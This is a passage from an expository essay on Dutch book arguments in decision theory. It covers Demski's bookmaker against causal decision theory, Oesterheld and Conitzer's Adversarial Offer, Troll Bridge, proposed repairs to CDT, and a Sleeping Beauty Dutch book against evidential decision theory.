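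The man should then expect to die wherever he goes, so under EDT he should choose the more comfortable city. If x is his credence that he will stay in Damascus, x is also his credence that the book names Damascus. Under CDT, staying therefore seems to give him a 1 − x chance of survival, and fleeing an x chance. The more confident he becomes that he will choose one city, the better the other looks. *Cheating Death in Damascus* counts this instability against the traditional solutions.

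The usual remedy is to let the agent settle at x = 0.5, where both cities offer an even chance. The online article *Death in Damascus* points out that this needs an extra rule, because at x = 0.5 every mixture of the two acts looks equally good, so the calculation gives no reason to stop at the even one.

At this resting point, the causal probability of survival is 0.5 for each act, while the probability conditional on each act is 0. Demski's bookmaker exploits this gap with two offers. When the agent chooses a city, it may also pay 1 for a ticket that pays 3 if it survives. After it has acted, but before it learns anything else, it may accept 0.5 in return for owing 3 if it survives.

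| | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| With the choice: buy the ticket for 1 | +2 | −1 |
| After the choice: take 0.5 and owe 3 on survival | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

While the agent is choosing, it values the ticket at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and buys it. After acting, it is sure the book names the city it is in, so it expects never to owe the 3 and takes the 0.5.

A sophisticated agent would foresee this. If the second offer went only to agents that had bought the ticket, the agent could refuse the ticket and break even, so the bookmaker makes the second offer either way. The agent then knows it will take the 0.5 with or without the ticket. When deciding whether to buy, it values that later trade at 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it expects to lose 1 without the ticket but is certain to lose 0.5 with it. Buying still looks better by 0.5, because the ticket protects the agent against its own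 later trade. An EDT agent refuses the ticket, takes the 0.5 and ends up ahead.

A cruder agent does worse. In *Death in Damascus*, it keeps its ordinary credence of 0.0001 that it will travel to Aleppo, concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city, and flees. It also pays 1 for a ticket that pays 11 if it survives. When it realises that the ticket is worthless, it sells it for 0.01, losing 0.99. An agent that settles at even odds avoids the most obvious error but would still value this ticket at 5.50.

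The loss depends on what Death can foresee. If the agent in effect tosses a coin, and Death cannot predict the result, the agent survives half the time in either city. The causal and conditional probabilities are then both 0.5, so the ticket is a good buy and the agent refuses the second offer.

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a related diagnosis using the Sleeping Beauty problem. It gives a Dutch book against CDT agents whose credence in heads on waking is 1/3. Hitchcock had already given one against those whose credence is 1/2, so CDT agents can be Dutch-booked with either of the usual answers. According to the paper, the fault is that CDT lets outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. Escaping from a Death who is never wrong is such an outcome.

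### Reversing the order of the trades

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski called his argument a rough sketch and asked what a general theorem would have to assume. In 2020 he replaced it with a version meant for any decision in which the two expectations differ for some act. In the new version, the first trade comes just before the choice and the second is part of it.

Suppose just before it decides, the agent has credence 0.4 that it will do a. Its causal expectation for a is 10 and its conditional expectation is 6. The bookmaker offers a contract that pays 10 − U if the agent does a and nothing otherwise, where U is the utility the agent actually gets from the original decision. If U is 7, the contract pays 3, and if U is 12, the agent owes 2. In effect, the agent sells its result for 10, and the sale is void unless it does a. The contract's price is a fee for entering this conditional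 bet, which the agent does not get back if the bet is void.

Before choosing, the agent values the contract at 0.4 × (10 − 6) = 1.6, so it pays 1.0 for it. When the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 0.5, so the agent can now perform each act with or without selling the contract.

- If the agent chooses a, it evaluates the contract by its causal expectation, as 10 − 10 = 0. Doing a and selling is worth 10.5, and doing a and keeping the contract is worth 10, so it sells.
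- If the agent chooses something else, the contract is void. Selling brings in 0.5 and keeping the contract brings in nothing, so it sells.

| | Does a | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice: buy the contract for 1.0 | (10 − U) − 1.0 | −1.0 |
| With the choice: sell it back for 0.5 | 0.5 − (10 − U) | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bookmaker needs only the agent's two expectations and its credence in a, all of which the agent has too. He doesn't need to know what the agent will do. If the conditional expectation were the higher one, he would offer a contract that pays U minus the causal expectation, and the rest would work the same way.

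As it stands, this version, unlike the first, lets an agent that foresees the resale avoid the loss by refusing to buy, since buying would leave it 0.5 down and refusing would leave it level. The remedy from the first version works here too. The bookmaker offers 0.5, along with the choice, to any agent that will take on the obligation to pay 10 − U if it does a, whether or not it bought the contract. An agent without the contract will accept, because the obligation has a causal value of zero. Beforehand, however, it values that future trade at 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1. If it buys the contract, it faces a certain loss of 0.5 instead, so even a sophisticated agent buys.

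### Beliefs, choices and the size of the bet

One commenter objected that CDT is a rule for making decisions, not for forming beliefs. The agent's credences can follow the conditional expectation throughout.

This reading of CDT is correct, but the argument doesn't require any other. When the agent buys the contract, it is not yet choosing a, so it can treat a like any other event and use its ordinary credences to value the contract at 1.6. But it chooses the resale together with an act, and CDT evaluates the two as a package. An agent could avoid the loss by using causal expectations for the act and conditional ones for the sale, but then it would no longer be following CDT when choosing among the packages.

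Another commenter asked whether buying the contract might change what the agent does later. If so, the 0.4 is out of date as soon as the agent pays. Demski replies that the bookmaker can multiply all the amounts by 0.001. The contract is then worth 0.0016, costs 0.0010 and resells for 0.0005, so the bet should be too small to change the agent's choice unless two acts are exactly tied. He adds that Dutch book arguments usually assume that bets do not change the probabilities, and that nobody objects when a voter bets on an election.

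The comparison with the voter is only partly reassuring, since the steward's bets on Juniper showed how far influence can distort a price. But this contract gives a CDT agent little reason to change its behaviour, because at the moment of choice the agent considers the contract worthless whichever act it takes, and the resale price is the same for every act. In Death in Damascus the two acts are tied, but the ticket there pays on survival in either city, so it favours neither.

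### An agent that knows what it will do

If the agent's credence in a is zero, the contract is worth nothing beforehand and the ratio formula leaves E(U | a) undefined. Demski regards the need for a positive probability as an essential limit on his argument.

A defender of CDT can rely heavily on this limit. An agent that knows its own beliefs and always takes the act with the highest causal expectation should be able to work out which act that is. It then has credence 1 in taking that act and 0 in taking any other. For an act with credence 1, the two expectations should agree, since bringing about something that was already certain changes nothing.

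In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, for example, an agent certain that it will take both boxes has credence 0.1 that the opaque box is full. The causal and conditional expectations of taking both boxes are then equal, at 0.1 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £101,000. For taking one box, the causal expectation is £100,000, while someone who trusts the predictor would put the conditional expectation at £900,000. This £800,000 difference concerns an act that the agent is sure it will not perform, so the agent would not buy the contract at any price.

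Demski has two replies. First, real agents seldom know for certain what they will do, partly because working it out takes effort. Second, many philosophers use CDT to judge anyone's choices, including those of people who do not follow it. They use the smoking gene case against EDT, even though it is hard to see how a consistent follower of either theory could end up in it. If CDT has to give good advice to every agent, it should not advise an uncertain one to sell the contract back. Demski also points out that the defence has a drawback, because an agent that always knows what it will do cannot settle on even odds between its two options in Death in Damascus.

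Some theories rule out credences of zero by design. An agent might explore by occasionally picking an act at random. Or it might follow the "chicken rule" and perform any act that it can prove it will not perform, so that a consistent agent can never prove that it will not perform an act. These devices make the argument apply more widely, but they also create new difficulties.

Demski also tried to extend the argument to acts of probability zero by stipulating a conditional expectation for them, say 6 again. The bookmaker pays the agent 0.1 to accept an obligation to hand over U − 6 if it does a. The agent accepts because it is sure it will not do a. When it chooses, doing a under this obligation has a causal value of 6, while doing a and paying 1 to cancel the obligation has a causal value of 10 − 1 = 9. So CDT ranks doing a and cancelling, which loses a net 0.9 on the two trades, above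 doing a and keeping the bet. But the agent does not do a, so the obligation is void and it keeps the 0.1. Demski accepts that this is not a Dutch book. It is weak evidence of any fault, since the conditional expectation is only stipulated.

### Whether choosing teaches the agent something

An agent can reasonably buy a ticket and later sell it at a loss if it has learned something in between. Perhaps the CDT agent learns, while it chooses, which act it will perform.

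Demski answers that the agent learns nothing new between the two trades, because considering what would happen if it did *a* is different from learning that it will do *a*. His other answer, which does not depend on this, is that a reasonable agent may sell the contract after some discoveries but not after every possible one. If the contract will be worth nothing to the agent whatever it learns, it should not be worth 1.6 now. The agent in Lewis's argument broke the same requirement, since its present price differed from the average of its later prices.

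But the agent might learn something that changes the causal expectation itself, a possibility Alex Mennen raised in a comment on the revised argument. Suppose the agent is uncertain only because it hasn't yet received some information, and by the time it acts it knows what it will do. If it has settled on a, its causal expectation for a now agrees with its conditional one. If both are still 6, the contract, which pays 10 − U, is worth 4, and the agent will not sell it for 0.5. The agent loses 0.5 if it settles on another act and gains 3 on average if it settles on a. By its own earlier credences, the purchase was therefore worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the bookmaker instead wrote the contract in terms of the later causal expectation, the contract would be worthless from the start, and the agent would not buy it.

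Demski grants that his argument covers only acts that still have positive probability directly before the decision. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, shows how much this can matter. He discusses Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, in which an agent may press a button and then bet that a reliable predictor foresaw its choice. These are the total payoffs:

| Plan | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
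|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, do not bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Do not press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

After either choice, the agent will trust the predictor and bet. Knowing this, it compares the first row with the third. If its credence that the prediction was "press" is above 0.5, it should press under CDT, and it is certain to lose $0.50. Ahmed calls this a Dutch book against CDT.

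Schwarz asks when the agent is supposed to have that credence. The agent may well start with a credence of 0.7, but this should change as it makes up its mind. If it decides not to press, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it expects to gain $0.50. That decision is the best stable state open to the agent, so best-equilibrium CDT picks it whatever the agent's initial credence. Permissive CDT may also allow the losing choice. Schwarz is unsure even of that, because an agent that had expected to press and then did not might think the predictor had made a mistake. The agent would then refuse the bet and break even instead of losing $0.50.

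The same defence weakens Demski's revised argument when deliberation can end in a firm decision. It does not help in Death in Damascus, because the agent can only settle on an even split between the cities, and in that state it still buys the ticket.

### Acts that happen by accident

Act a can also have a positive probability if the agent sometimes does it without choosing it. Mennen considers an agent that prefers another act, b, but does a with probability 0.01 as exploration. With the same expectations as before, the contract is worth 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. Suppose the agent buys it for 0.02 and can sell it back for 0.01.

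The agent chooses "*b* and sell". In 99% of cases it does *b* and loses 0.01. In the other 1%, exploration makes it do *a* without selling, so it still holds a contract worth 4 on average. It therefore sells the contract exactly when the contract is void. Mennen adds that if the agent could decide whether to sell after exploration had picked *a*, it would keep the contract. The causal expectation of 10 was for choosing *a* deliberately, but here exploration picked it.

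Demski accepts that this agent is not open to a Dutch book, but replies that CDT still recommends one to it. An agent judging a as a deliberate choice would be told to sell. This seems to me to be the weakest of his replies. *(see below)*

The 10 is the expected value of deciding on a, and the 6 is the expected value of a happening, which it mostly does by accident. These are different events, so their values can differ. If the agent's act is its decision, and a random override is part of the world it acts in, CDT gives it no reason to sell for too little.

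The same point applies to a case that a commenter named Diffractor raised against the first argument. An agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10, and it loses another 1,000 if a cosmic ray strikes it. It almost never goes right unless a ray has struck it, so the causal expectation of going right is −10 and the conditional one is −1,010. To use the first argument, the bookmaker has to tempt the agent to go right, perhaps with a ticket that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right unharmed. But going right with that ticket is worth −10 + 12 − 1 = 1, which is better than going left. Going right is then no longer a sign of a ray, so the two expectations no longer differ and the bookmaker has no gap to exploit.

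Demski's answer was to trade before the choice and keep the stakes tiny. Suppose the chance that a ray strikes the agent and sends it right is one in a million. Beforehand, the agent pays one millionth for a ticket that pays 2 in that event, so the ticket is worth two millionths. As part of choosing the left path, the agent sells the ticket back for a tenth of a millionth, because the ticket is void if it goes left, and so loses nine tenths of a millionth overall.

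But the agent sells at that price only if it assumes that choosing left guarantees going left. If it allows for a ray diverting it after it has chosen, the ticket is still worth two millionths, and the agent keeps it. If the ray strikes before the agent can choose, the agent never makes the sale, and the ticket pays 2. Accidents are therefore a poor source of the positive probability that Demski needs. His argument is more convincing for an agent that is undecided or cannot work out its own decision in time.

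### Why unlikely acts cost less

Before the choice, the agent will pay at most P(a) times the gap between the two expectations. With a gap of 4, this is 1.6 when P(a) is 0.4 and 0.0004 when P(a) is 0.0001. The bookmaker cannot make the agent lose more than it paid, so the possible loss shrinks in proportion to P(a). Similarly, the sure loss from a wrongly priced conditional ticket is the pricing error times the probability of the condition.

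On the traditional view, any sure loss is a fault, however small. Demski also considers a more lenient standard from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to claims it cannot yet prove. Such a reasoner may lose a little money to bookmakers, but not an unlimited amount. By this standard, an agent can tolerate a large gap for an act it will hardly ever perform, and can take longer to correct it.

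He conjectures that in many settings the gap will close by itself. If an agent's two expectations for action a differ widely, it would learn something valuable by trying a, and a patient agent that doesn't fear irreversible harm will sometimes do so. An agent that thinks a might be a trap has no such reason to try it, so its two expectations may differ forever.

### Agreement without choosing EDT

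Demski concludes that the causal expectation of an act should equal its conditional expectation whenever the act has positive probability. He does not think this vindicates EDT, which uses only conditional expectations. One reason is that causal expectations are still defined for acts of probability zero. His main reason is a problem he explains in *Troll Bridge*, where he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

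An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. The agent follows EDT with a chicken rule. If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses, and otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expectation. The troll counts crossing under the chicken rule as a bad reason. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove, and it reasons about itself as follows:

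1. Suppose there were a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. I would then expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I could cross only under the chicken rule.
3. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to −10.

The agent has proved that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system of this kind that can prove such a conditional can also prove the claim itself. So the agent proves that crossing leads to −10 and doesn't cross. It would make the same choice even if it stood to lose only 0.000001 in the explosion and had great confidence in its own logic. Yet an agent that crossed because it expected to gain would have got 10.

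One commenter found the agent's reasoning perfectly sane, since crossing would show that something is wrong with an agent that requires proof. Demski agrees that the reasoning is not obviously absurd, but compares it to that of a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, and a mad player would then lose. Such a player has not yet evaluated the move itself. Similarly, EDT refuses to smoke in the gene case because it treats smoking as a symptom of the gene.

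In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes that the conditional and causal expectations should be equal without the agent deriving one from the other. Suppose both are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so a bookmaker has no gap to exploit. In the first step of the argument above, the supposed proof would lower the conditional expectation of crossing, but it need not lower the causal one. The agent would still cross, and for a good reason, so the bridge would stand. The third step therefore fails, so there is no proof and both expectations stay at 10.

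Demski had not built a theory that guarantees this agreement when he made the proposal. Even such a theory would leave some of the hardest cases unresolved, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the two expectations already agree.

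## Testing an agent with offers that depend on a prediction

Demski's bookmaker can exploit a CDT agent only over an act the agent thinks it might perform. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that works whatever the agent believes about its own choice.

They wanted a better argument than the familiar one that CDT agents end up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent loses no money there, because it expects the opaque box to be empty and so would not pay more than £1,000 to play. A predictor can also make any decision theory look bad by rewarding people who follow a different one. An agent that gives away money it could have kept is harder to excuse. People also have a reason to seek out such an agent, whereas few would set up Newcomb's problem at their own expense.

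### Two boxes for sale

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at a price of 1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put 3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted "Box 1", only Box 2 contains money, and if she predicted "neither", both boxes do. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

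Whichever box the buyer takes contains 3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. Its expected content is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the buyer loses 0.25 on average. An EDT agent therefore buys nothing.

A CDT agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be its credences that the seller predicted Box 1, Box 2 and neither. Box 1 is full unless she predicted Box 1, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For Box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁. Since the three credences add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to

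(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. They cannot both be below 0.5, so at least one box has an expected content of 0.5 × 3 = 1.50 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.50 more than buying nothing.

The proof allows any credences at all. Fusco defends CDT in a different pair of bets by letting the agent's credences shift as it deliberates, but that would not help here, because some box looks like a bargain after every shift. Nor can the agent settle on a stable decision, as it could in Psycho Insurance. Suppose the seller's errors are split evenly between the two wrong predictions. The causal values are then:

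| The agent is sure it will | Buy Box 1 | Buy Box 2 | Buy neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Box 1 | −0.25 | +1.625 | 0 |
| Buy Box 2 | +1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy neither | +1.625 | +1.625 | 0 |

In every row, another option looks better to the agent than the one it is sure it will choose. After paying for a box, the agent takes its own purchase into account and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 0.75.

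Oesterheld and Conitzer let a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and close them, so the seller knows no more about the contents than the buyer. A seller who made the prediction himself would seem to know something the buyer does not, which would break the rule about what a bookmaker may know. Using a third party should satisfy even a stricter rule, that the whole process of choosing which bets to offer may not use information the agent lacks. The buyer gets the same offer whatever the prediction was, so he learns nothing about the prediction from the offer. Betty's bookmaker, by contrast, offered her a ticket on heads only when the coin had landed tails.

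### Paying to avoid the offer

A perfect seller would take 1 from the buyer every time, but with an imperfect seller the buyer loses only on average. A causal theorist can dispute that average loss, since EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate an expected loss. An imperfect seller could try to make the loss certain by letting the buyer return his box for a small fee, since he regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it. But a buyer who foresees that he will return the box can save the fee by not buying it.

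Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the buyer pay in advance to avoid the offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules but cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

| | Prediction right (0.75) | Prediction wrong (0.25) | Expected result |
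|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on Monday | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Refuse on Monday, buy a box on Tuesday | −1 | +2 | −0.25 |
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Monday, a CDT buyer treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event, including what it would indicate about the prediction. He knows that he will buy a box if he gets the chance and that he will lose 0.25 on average. This foresight leads him to pay 0.20 to avoid the offer. He therefore loses money for certain, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. This single payment has the same effect as a Dutch book, which usually consists of several bets.

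Paying the fee is reasonable because it limits the buyer's loss from Tuesday's choice, which both he and the seller expect to be a bad one. He would also pay if he followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller expects to gain 0.25 on Tuesday and so hopes the buyer will refuse to pay.

*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence, as in the argument for conditionalization, from those that reveal "self-doubt", as in van Fraassen's argument for Reflection. Monday's payment seems to reveal self-doubt, and the buyer has good grounds for it, like the driver on her way to the party. However, he never makes the faulty choice, because he has paid to avoid it.

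### Can the buyer avoid being predicted?

The seller can profit from a CDT agent even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, although a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict the agent well enough. She would be right half the time by guessing at random which box the agent will buy. If she is right with probability 0.5 + ε, she can make money by replacing the 3 with any amount between 2 and 2 / (1 − 2ε). At an accuracy of 0.55, for example, she could use 2.10. The CDT agent would value at least one box at 1.05 or more, but the box it bought would be worth 0.45 × 2.10 = 0.945.

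The offer also depends on the buyer not minding risk. A cautious buyer might turn down even odds of losing 1 or gaining 2. A seller who is right 90% of the time could offer him a payout of 9 instead of 3 and still gain 0.10 on average.

People are predictable enough for such a test, even when being predictable makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose such a program paid its opponent 6 for a win and took 5 for a loss. Whatever the program is about to throw, the opponent's three possible throws pay 6, −5 and 0 in some order, so their average is 1/3. At least one throw therefore has a causal value of 1/3 or more, and a CDT agent will play. But if the agent wins 100 rounds and loses 161, it will be down 205.

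The defender could say that a predictable person is not really following CDT. But then a computer program that always makes the same choice in the same situation could not follow CDT if the seller can read its code. A theory of rational choice seems too demanding if only agents who can outwit their opponents can follow it.

Another response is to admit that the offer is possible but call it irrelevant, because CDT isn't meant for such cases. This is consistent, but it weakens the case for CDT. The offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to argue that CDT is better than EDT. If cases with predictions of an agent's choice are outside CDT's scope, causal theorists lose that argument too. We would also still want a theory of how predictable agents should choose.

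### What changes between Monday and Tuesday?

The remaining defence is to accept the loss but deny that it shows a fault. On this view, an agent sees a decision differently at different times, so its choices need not be consistent. Causal theorists already say this about an agent in Newcomb's problem that would pay to commit itself before the prediction is made but not afterwards, and evidential theorists can say it about the version with transparent boxes.

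In Newcomb's problem the prediction explains the change, and when the boxes are transparent, seeing the money explains it. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence it on either day. He learns nothing about it in between, and his tastes stay the same. The only difference is that on Monday the purchase is a future act, and on Tuesday he is choosing it. He treats the purchase as evidence about the boxes on Monday and again after he has paid, but not while he is deciding.

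Schwarz would point out that this is still a real change, because on Monday the buyer does not control what he will do on Tuesday. But that is true of every series of choices, so the argument would excuse any conflict between them. Someone might accept that and reject all Dutch book arguments over time, as Hedden does. The case against CDT could then no longer rely on the sure loss, but the buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer would still lose 0.25 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer also note that it would be odd to use Dutch books to argue for maximising expected utility and then disregard them here.

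### Which repairs stop which loss

If the defences fail, CDT needs changing. The proposed repairs do not all prevent the same losses:

| Repair | Stops the expected loss of 0.25? | Stops the sure loss of 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a box at random | Only if the seller can neither foresee nor punish it | Same condition |
| Allowing only ratifiable choices | Only if random choice works | Same condition |
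| Following the plan one would have adopted | No, if the plan is made on Monday | Yes |
| Sets of probabilities and the worst case | Yes, if the set stays wide enough | Same condition |
| Replacing CDT with EDT | Yes | Yes |

If the seller cannot foresee how a coin will land, a buyer who tosses one to choose a box gains at least 1.50 − 1 = 0.50 on average. He would then have no reason to pay on Monday. But CDT never requires him to toss the coin. When the two boxes look equally good, it allows him to toss the coin or to break the tie alphabetically. Even if the seller cannot foresee how the coin will land, she may foresee that he will toss one, and can then leave both boxes empty.

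This response can backfire. If the buyer assigns probability r to the seller having predicted a coin toss, he can be sure only that some box has an expected content of at least 1.50 × (1 − r). Once r exceeds 1/3, this minimum is below the price, so he may decline and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch him and empty both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to pay 1 for an empty box, so he picks a box without tossing, and the original argument applies. They see no reason to think that detecting a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice.

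The rule that a choice must be ratifiable also depends on the coin. Without it, none of the three options is ratifiable, as the table of causal values shows. If a coin is available and the seller ignores it, choosing each box with probability 0.5 is ratifiable. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, no option is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure he will toss the coin expects the boxes to be empty and would rather decline, while a buyer who is sure he will decline expects them to be full and would rather buy. A defender could suppose that the seller cannot predict even whether the buyer will randomise, but this goes back to claiming that the buyer is unpredictable.

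Another repair tells the agent to carry out the plan that CDT would have liked to commit it to. On Monday the buyer has four plans: pay to cancel, buy Box 1, buy Box 2 or refuse everything. Refusing everything leaves him 0.20 better off than paying to cancel, whatever the prediction was, so he does not pay. But the prediction is already fixed on Monday, so a plan to buy one of the boxes still looks best. He follows it and loses 0.25 on average, which seems worse than the sure loss of 0.20 he avoided.

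If he had made the plan before Sunday, he would have known that his choice of plan would affect the prediction, and he would not have planned to buy a particular box. So what the repair recommends depends on when the agent is supposed to have made its plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer use an example to show that this can be arbitrary. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces Newcomb's problem. If the relevant plan is the one the agent would have made before its first decision, it should take one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and it should take both boxes. It is also unclear what the repair implies if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his decision theory, makes Monday's decision for him.

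In the most interesting repair, the agent has a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, and judges each act by its worst expected value over the set. Suppose one assignment gives Box 1 a probability of 0.25 of being full, and another gives Box 2 the same probability. Each purchase has a worst expected value of −0.25. Declining has a worst expected value of 0, so the agent declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by £1,000 on every assignment, so its worst expected value is also higher. The repair therefore keeps CDT's central claim that an agent should take the act that pays more in every state it cannot influence.

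However, the agent will decline only if, for each box, its set includes an assignment that gives the box a probability below 1/3 of being full. If every assignment gives each box a probability of at least 0.4, the worst expected value of buying a box is at least 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.20, and the agent buys. The set must also stay wide after the agent has decided. An agent that is sure it will decline, and trusts the seller, should think that each box is full with probability at least 0.75, and if it acted on that belief it would buy.

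An agent that follows the worst-case rule would also pay 2 for both boxes together if the seller allowed it, because at least one is always full, yet it will not pay 1 for either box alone. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must accept at least one of two bets when one of them is bound to win. An expected utility maximiser does so, and that is how the seller makes money from it. This seems to me a good reason to doubt the requirement, but not to think that the worst-case rule is right in general.

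Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, keep CDT but have the agent believe that it may be a simulation run by the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent's credence in this is 0.5, CDT favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill it. The paper proves that, for a large class of problems, CDT permits the best advance policy if the agent has suitable beliefs of this kind.

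The proofs require an agent that can randomise and predictions that vary continuously with the agent's probability of each act. A seller who leaves both boxes empty at any sign of randomising breaks the second condition, because her response changes completely when the agent's probability of buying Box 1 falls from 1 to 0.999. So this repair is vulnerable to the same tactic as flipping a coin.

### Blaming the agent's separate choices

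In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow defends causal theorists who lose money in this way. In his main case, the one with three boxes in a cycle, the agent picks a box and then pays $60 to exchange it for the next. If the predictions are right 80% of the time and the errors are split evenly, the agent gets nothing from the final box with probability 0.8, wins $100 with probability 0.1, and loses $100 with probability 0.1. The final box therefore has an expected value of zero, and the agent loses $60 on average.

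The case is a problem for more than standard CDT, because it requires only what Gallow calls Minimal CDT. Under Minimal CDT, an agent choosing between two options must take X rather than Y if X has the higher causal value both when the agent is sure it will take X and when it is sure it will take Y. Exchanging the box meets this condition, but buying a box in the Adversarial Offer does not. Buying Box 1 looks better than declining to an agent that is sure it will decline, but worse to an agent that is sure it will buy Box 1. Someone could therefore accept Minimal CDT and still turn down the seller.

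Gallow admits that causal theorists cannot blame the loss on worse opportunities, the way they do in Newcomb's problem. An agent that was indifferent between the boxes would have the same opportunities and would keep its $60. He calls the loss an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". In a tragedy of the commons, each herder reasonably adds one more animal, and together they ruin the pasture. An agent that cannot bind its future self is like a series of separate agents, each choosing reasonably but unable to coordinate.

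On this reading, the buyer pays Monday's fee because they cannot commit in advance, and neither day's choice is irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead trace the fee to a bad choice on Tuesday. I find their reading more convincing for this case. The herders ruin the pasture because each wants more grass for his own animals, but the buyer wants the same money in the same account on both days. Even without the Monday offer, when there is only one choice and no earlier or later self to blame, the buyer still loses 0.25 on average.

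Gallow does not discuss the Adversarial Offer, but the revised version of CDT that he prefers can be applied to it. This version scores each of two acts by how much better it looks than the other to an agent that is sure of doing it, and favours the act with the higher score. Buying Box 1 looks worse than declining by 0.25 to an agent that is sure it will buy, while declining looks worse than buying Box 1 by 1.625 to an agent that is sure it will decline. The revised theory therefore also recommends buying a box. Gallow's defence may excuse conflicts between choices made at different times, but it does not answer the objection raised by the single offer.

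### A sure loss for EDT

An EDT agent turns down both of the seller's offers, but Conitzer has constructed a Dutch book against EDT too. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. "Halfers" think her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

In Hitchcock's bets against halfers, a ticket sold on Sunday costs 15 and pays 30 on tails, and a ticket sold at each waking costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers each price fair, so she buys every ticket and loses 5 however the coin lands. But a halfer who follows EDT will not buy the second ticket. She reasons that if the coin landed tails, she buys it at both wakings and loses 20, while on heads she gains only 10.

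Briggs generalised this. An EDT halfer multiplies the stakes in each world by the number of times she wakes there, while a CDT thirder multiplies her credence in each world by that number. The two accept the same bets, and neither is open to a Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer view by pairing it with EDT and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

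Conitzer points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In his variant, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a second bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

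| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday (each 1/4) | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Second bet on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Second bet on Tuesday | not offered | +9 | +9 | not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Agents following either theory accept the first bet, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences are still possible, and each contains one white room, so halfers and thirders should both give each sequence a credence of 1/3. A CDT agent expects the second bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than 24, so it refuses the bet.

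An EDT agent takes its acceptance as a sign that it also accepts in the black room, because the two situations are alike except for the colour. It therefore values the bet at

2/3 × (9 + 9) − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

and accepts. It will do the same in a black room, so it loses 2 for certain.

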